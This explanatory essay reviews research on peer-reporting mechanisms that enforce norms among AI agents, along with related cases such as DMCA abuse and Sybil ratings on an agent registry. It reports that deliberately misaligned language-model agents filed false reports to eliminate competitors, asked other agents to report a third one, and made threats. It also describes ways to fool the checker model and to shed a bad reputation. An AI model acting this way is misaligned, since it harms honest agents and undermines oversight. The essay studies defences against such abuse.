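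This system can catch every violation if violations are accidental, but not if they are deliberate. If monitors caught every bad post, nobody would submit one, so checking would earn nothing and the monitors would stop. Bad posts would then be profitable again. The system can sustain only enough checking to make a bad post earn no more than a good one on average. In the counter example, where jumping earns 10 points and waiting earns 7.2, that means checking 28% of the time. The designer can make violations as rare as desired, but only by paying monitors more for each one they find. For a violation rate of 1%, the reward would be 100 tokens.

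False reports aren't a problem in this system because Alechina and colleagues assume that an agent that finds a violation can prove it with almost no effort. Often nobody can do this. For example, a clerk who is told that the third customer in line pushed in ten minutes ago has to investigate, take the reporter's word or ignore the report.

Google often takes the reporter's word. US copyright law encourages search engines to remove a page quickly once somebody swears that it infringes a copyright, and Google receives such notices for more than 600 million web addresses a year. In its *Complaint* (2023), a lawsuit filed in California, Google accuses two people of using at least 65 accounts to send false notices against more than 117,000 addresses, mostly to get rival T-shirt sellers out of Google's search results. According to TorrentFreak's *Google Requests Default Judgment Against DMCA Scammers*,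 the defendants didn't respond, so nobody has argued their side.

### Reporting rivals in three simulated settings

*Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* tested whether language-model agents would do the same under its simplest mechanism, where one report is enough to remove an agent. The agents competed in three settings for up to 15 rounds:

- In social media marketing, each agent advertised a product. In every round, 64 simulated users could each vote for one post, and an agent earned a point per vote. The norms, adapted from Meta's advertising rules, banned deceptive claims, among other things.
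- In the chatbot competition, two agents at a time answered the same request, and five simulated users picked the better answer. The norms came from OpenAI's policies.
- In the fishery, agents shared a lake of 3,000 fish and could each catch up to 100 per round. The remaining fish reproduced, but if fewer than 100 were left, the fishery closed for good. The norms, based on a United Nations code, required sustainable fishing and honest reporting of catches.

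Half of the agents in each run were badly behaved. Some had been fine-tuned on bad advice and insecure code, both unrelated to the three settings. Others were prompted to win at all costs, and the more extreme prompts also included suggestions or direct orders to use reports to remove competitors. All agents read the norms and an instruction to report violations. After each run, GPT-5 mini judged which agents had broken a norm.

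In the marketing and chatbot settings, the fine-tuned bad agents filed many false reports, and the mechanism removed compliant agents almost as fast as violators. In the fishery, their reports were mostly accurate, and the mechanism removed violators faster.

The researchers attribute the difference to what agents gain when another agent is removed. The 16 marketing agents share 64 votes, an average of four each. Removing any one of them raises the average for the others to about 4.27, whether or not its posts were honest. In the fishery, the lake can replace at most 225 fish per round, or about 11 for each of 20 agents. Removing an agent that catches 100 fish leaves 100 more for the others, while removing one that catches its fair share leaves only 11 more. An accurate report therefore frees about nine times as many fish as a false one.

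This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because agents still gain from 11 extra fish and lose nothing by filing a false report. What agents could see may also matter. Fishery agents saw everyone's catch as a number, while marketing agents saw only the 4 to 16 most popular posts, so some of their false reports may have been careless guesses. The judge found violations by about 55% of agents in the fishery and 56% in the chatbot competition, so the contrast isn't simply due to the fishery having more offenders.

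The agents' written reasoning suggests that at least some of the false reports were deliberate. One marketing agent reported a competitor because "it's always good to eliminate competition". Only fine-tuned bad agents reasoned this way explicitly. A few also messaged other agents asking them to report a third, or threatened to report somebody themselves. Agents built on another model, GPT-OSS-120B, showed the same overall pattern.

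Bad agents that followed a prompt were less selective. Even those told only to win at all costs filed many false reports in the fishery, and the mechanism removed most of the agents within three rounds.

### Five ways to handle a report

The first of the study's five mechanisms removes every reported agent. In the second, a very small language model reads the norms, the reporter's reason and the accused agent's last three rounds of actions, and the system removes the accused only if the model finds a clear violation. This stops many false reports, but every report requires a check, and an agent whose report fails can file another in the next round.

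The third mechanism also removes the reporter if the checker rejects the report. This soon removes agents that file many false reports, but also honest agents that make mistakes or whose accurate reports the checker wrongly rejects. If the checker rejected 10% of accurate reports, an honest agent would have only a 35% chance of filing ten accurate reports without being removed.

The fourth mechanism weights reports by the reporter's record. Each agent has a reputation

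ρ = (α + v) / (α + β + v + f)

where v is the number of its reports that passed the check and f the number that failed. With the study's values of α = 2 and β = 1, a new agent starts at 2/3. When an agent files a report, the system adds the agent's reputation to a running total for the accused. Once the total reaches 2/3, the small model checks the accused, the reputations of all the reporters go up or down, and the total returns to zero. A single report from a new agent is enough to trigger a check, but an agent with a poor record needs either help from others or several rounds.

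An agent can exploit this formula by mixing accurate and false reports. Two accurate reports make up for each false one, so a third of its reports can be false without its reputation staying below the starting value for long. Counting each false report k times makes this harder. With k = 3, at most a seventh can be false.

The fifth mechanism makes each false report more expensive than the last. The first counts k times, the second 2k times, the third 3k times, and so on:

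ρ = (α + v) / (α + β + v + k(1 + 2 + … + f))

The table compares the three formulas for an agent with ten accurate and ten false reports, using k = 3. The study analyses the middle version mathematically but doesn't include it in the main experiments.

| Weight of false reports | Reputation | Reports needed to get one agent checked | Accurate reports needed to offset ten false ones |
|---|---|---|---|
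| Same as accurate ones | 12/23 = 0.52 | 2 | 20 |
| Three times as much | 12/43 = 0.28 | 3 | 60 |
| Escalating | 12/178 = 0.07 | 10 | 330 |

The figures in the third column apply only if nobody else reports the same target. An agent can report each target only once per round, so the agent in the last row would need ten of the 15 rounds to get one competitor checked, and the check might clear that competitor.

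Escalation has a drawback for honest agents in long-running systems. If one in 20 of an agent's reports is wrong, its reputation is 0.68 after 100 reports but only 0.20 after 1,000. Any constant error rate eventually pushes reputation towards zero, though 15 rounds were too few for this to matter much.

The EU's Digital Services Act, in the text published by the Council of the European Union, contains similar rules for reports by people. Online platforms must give priority to notices from approved "trusted flaggers". After a warning, they must also temporarily stop processing notices from anyone who frequently files clearly unfounded ones. To decide who does, they must look only at notices from a certain period and consider both the number and the share that were unfounded. If the escalating formula also counted only recent reports, an honest agent could recover from old mistakes.

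### Which mechanism worked best?

The researchers tested all five mechanisms in 12 combinations of the three settings and four kinds of bad agent. They scored each mechanism by comparing the share of violators it removed with the share of compliant agents it removed. A score of 1 is no better than removing agents at random. A score of 2 means roughly that by the time the mechanism has removed 10% of compliant agents, it has removed 20% of violators.

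| Mechanism | Marketing, fine-tuned | Chatbots, fine-tuned | Fishery, fine-tuned | Lowest score of 12 | Times ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove on report | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 0.74 | 0 |
| Check first | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 | 0.92 | 2 |
| Punish failed reports | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 | 0.72 | 5 |
| Weight by reputation | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 | 1.25 | 1 |
| Escalating penalties | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 | 1.77 | 4 |

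No mechanism was best in all 12 combinations. The escalating version ranked first or second in 11 of them, and its lowest score was well above the other mechanisms' lowest scores. Punishing failed reports ranked first more often, but its five wins all came against agents whose prompts suggested or ordered abusing reports. Such agents file so many false reports that removing the reporters removes most of the troublemakers. Against fine-tuned agents in the chatbot competition, the same mechanism did worse than removing agents at random.

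Designers should therefore punish failed reports if they know that the bad agents will flood the system with false ones, and choose escalation if they don't know what to expect. Small differences between scores mean little, though, because the escalating version scored 3.40 instead of 2.76 for fine-tuned marketing agents in a further test with the same settings and half as many runs.

The experiment shows how well these mechanisms filter reports, but not whether they deter false ones. The only warning in the prompt was that a reported agent might be banned, and agents received no feedback on whether their own reports had passed the check. An agent that knew its reputation might file fewer false reports, or it might build a good record first and save its false reports for its most dangerous competitor.

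The escalating version also never removes an agent for lying. A false report only reduces the weight of the agent's later reports, so an agent that breaks no other norm can keep filing false ones. This protects honest agents that make mistakes, but the system can remove bad agents only after others report them.

### What checking costs as agents multiply

The escalating version, which weights reports by reputation, used almost the same computation for checking on average as the check-first mechanism, even though reports from agents with poor records rarely trigger a check. It used up to 37% less in eight of the 12 combinations and up to 71% more in the other four. Reputation may not have reduced checking overall because a better mechanism keeps more honest agents in the system, and they go on filing reports. The main benefit of reputation in these tests was therefore better decisions.

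Relying on reports can also require more checks than central monitoring. A central monitor that looks at each of 64 agents once per round makes 64 checks. The check-first mechanism makes one check per report, so it makes fewer checks only if agents file fewer than one report each per round on average. If every agent reported every other agent, it would make 64 × 63 = 4,032 checks per round. Limiting how many checks one agent can trigger is therefore more important in a large group than in a small one.

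Individual agents didn't clearly abuse the system more in larger groups. The fine-tuned bad agents filed false reports at roughly the same rate in marketing and chatbot groups of 16, 32 and 64, and there was no clear trend in fisheries with 4 to 20 agents. An agent calculating carefully might have changed its rate with group size, because removing one marketing agent raises the others' average votes by 6.7% in a group of 16 but only 1.6% in a group of 64. The researchers suggest that even a small gain is enough, because a reporter loses nothing by filing a false report under the simplest mechanism. They also consider it possible that the models weren't sophisticated enough to adjust their strategy.

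Even at a constant rate, larger groups create more work for the system. If each agent files the same number of reports, a check-first mechanism needs four times as many checks for a group four times as large. The researchers didn't report how the five mechanisms performed at each group size, so the results don't show whether escalation works as well with 64 agents as with 16.

### Who counts as a violator?

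The scores depend on GPT-5 mini's judgments about who broke a norm. A more expensive system based on GPT-5.4 agreed with it on 89% of marketing agents, 81% of chatbots and 82% of fishery agents. When they disagreed, GPT-5 mini had usually missed a violation. In the fishery, it cleared 218 agents, but the GPT-5.4 system found violations by 81 of them, or 37%. Some of the removals that the study counts as mistakes, and some of the reports it counts as false, may therefore have been correct.

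Agents could also try to fool the small model that checks reports during a run. Its prompt includes the reporter's reason, so a skilled agent might write one that gets a false report against an innocent competitor accepted, while a violator could word its posts to look harmless. The study didn't test these attacks. If a false report succeeded, it would also make reputation less reliable, because the system would count the report as accurate and raise the liar's standing.

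Dividing agents into good and bad also makes the problem easier than it often is in practice. A customer may report queue-jumpers honestly all morning, then falsely report the person ahead when the soup is running out. Escalation is designed for such mixed behaviour, but the tests included no group of agents that behaved well at first and badly later.

### When a bad reputation can be thrown away

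None of the agents in these tests could come back under a new name. In an open system, an agent with a reputation of 0.07 could open a new account at 0.67, where a single report is enough to trigger a check. The formula would then penalise only agents that keep their identities. The sellers in Google's lawsuit allegedly used 65 accounts, so keeping a separate record for each would have split their false notices into 65 much shorter histories.

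In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) studied a real system where identities are easy to create. ERC-8004 is a standard for public blockchain registries where AI agents can register and others can rate them. By May 2026, more than 170,000 agents had registered on three blockchains. The account that owns an agent can't rate it, but the owner can easily rate it from another account.

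Xiong and colleagues looked for coordinated fake reviewers by finding accounts that had received their first money from the same source. This flagged 59% to 91% of reviewers, depending on the blockchain. Some of these reviewers may have been genuine, since unrelated accounts can share a source of money. But the largest groups also rated many agents one after another, giving them similar ratings and the same labels, which is more typical of automated reviews. On two of the blockchains, removing the flagged ratings left 78% and 87% of rated agents with no valid rating.

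A rating costs between a quarter of a cent and six cents, and one is often enough to change an agent's standing. The registry's built-in summary is a simple average, with almost no limit on the size of a rating. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, but a single rating of about −155,000 would have lowered its average to zero. If the registry used the median instead, an attacker would need about as many fake ratings as there are honest ones. That protects an agent only if fake ratings are expensive, and 1,552 of them would cost about four dollars at a quarter of a cent each.

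Alechina and colleagues give newcomers no tokens, so an agent that leaves and comes back has to earn the right to post again. A reputation system could likewise start newcomers at 0.1 instead of 0.67, so that it would take seven of them to get somebody checked. This would slow down an attacker with a few accounts, but the system would also ignore an honest newcomer who is the only witness to a violation. The change would hardly help against an attacker who can easily open seven accounts.

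Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026), in *Dissociative Identity*, argue that reputation can't work for language-model agents even if their names are permanent. An owner can replace the model, prompt or memory behind a name, so a good record may describe an agent that no longer exists. They add that a bad reputation may not trouble an agent or change its behaviour the way it would with a person. They therefore recommend restricting and monitoring agents' actions instead of rating the agents afterwards.

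The second of these objections is less serious for the mechanisms in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, which use reputation to decide whose reports to check. This can work even if an agent doesn't care about its reputation, as long as its past reports help to predict its future ones. The first objection is harder to answer, because if an owner puts a new model behind an old name, the record no longer predicts anything. The system could reset an agent's reputation whenever its model or prompt changes, but it would have to detect the change, and an owner could then clear a bad record by changing either one.
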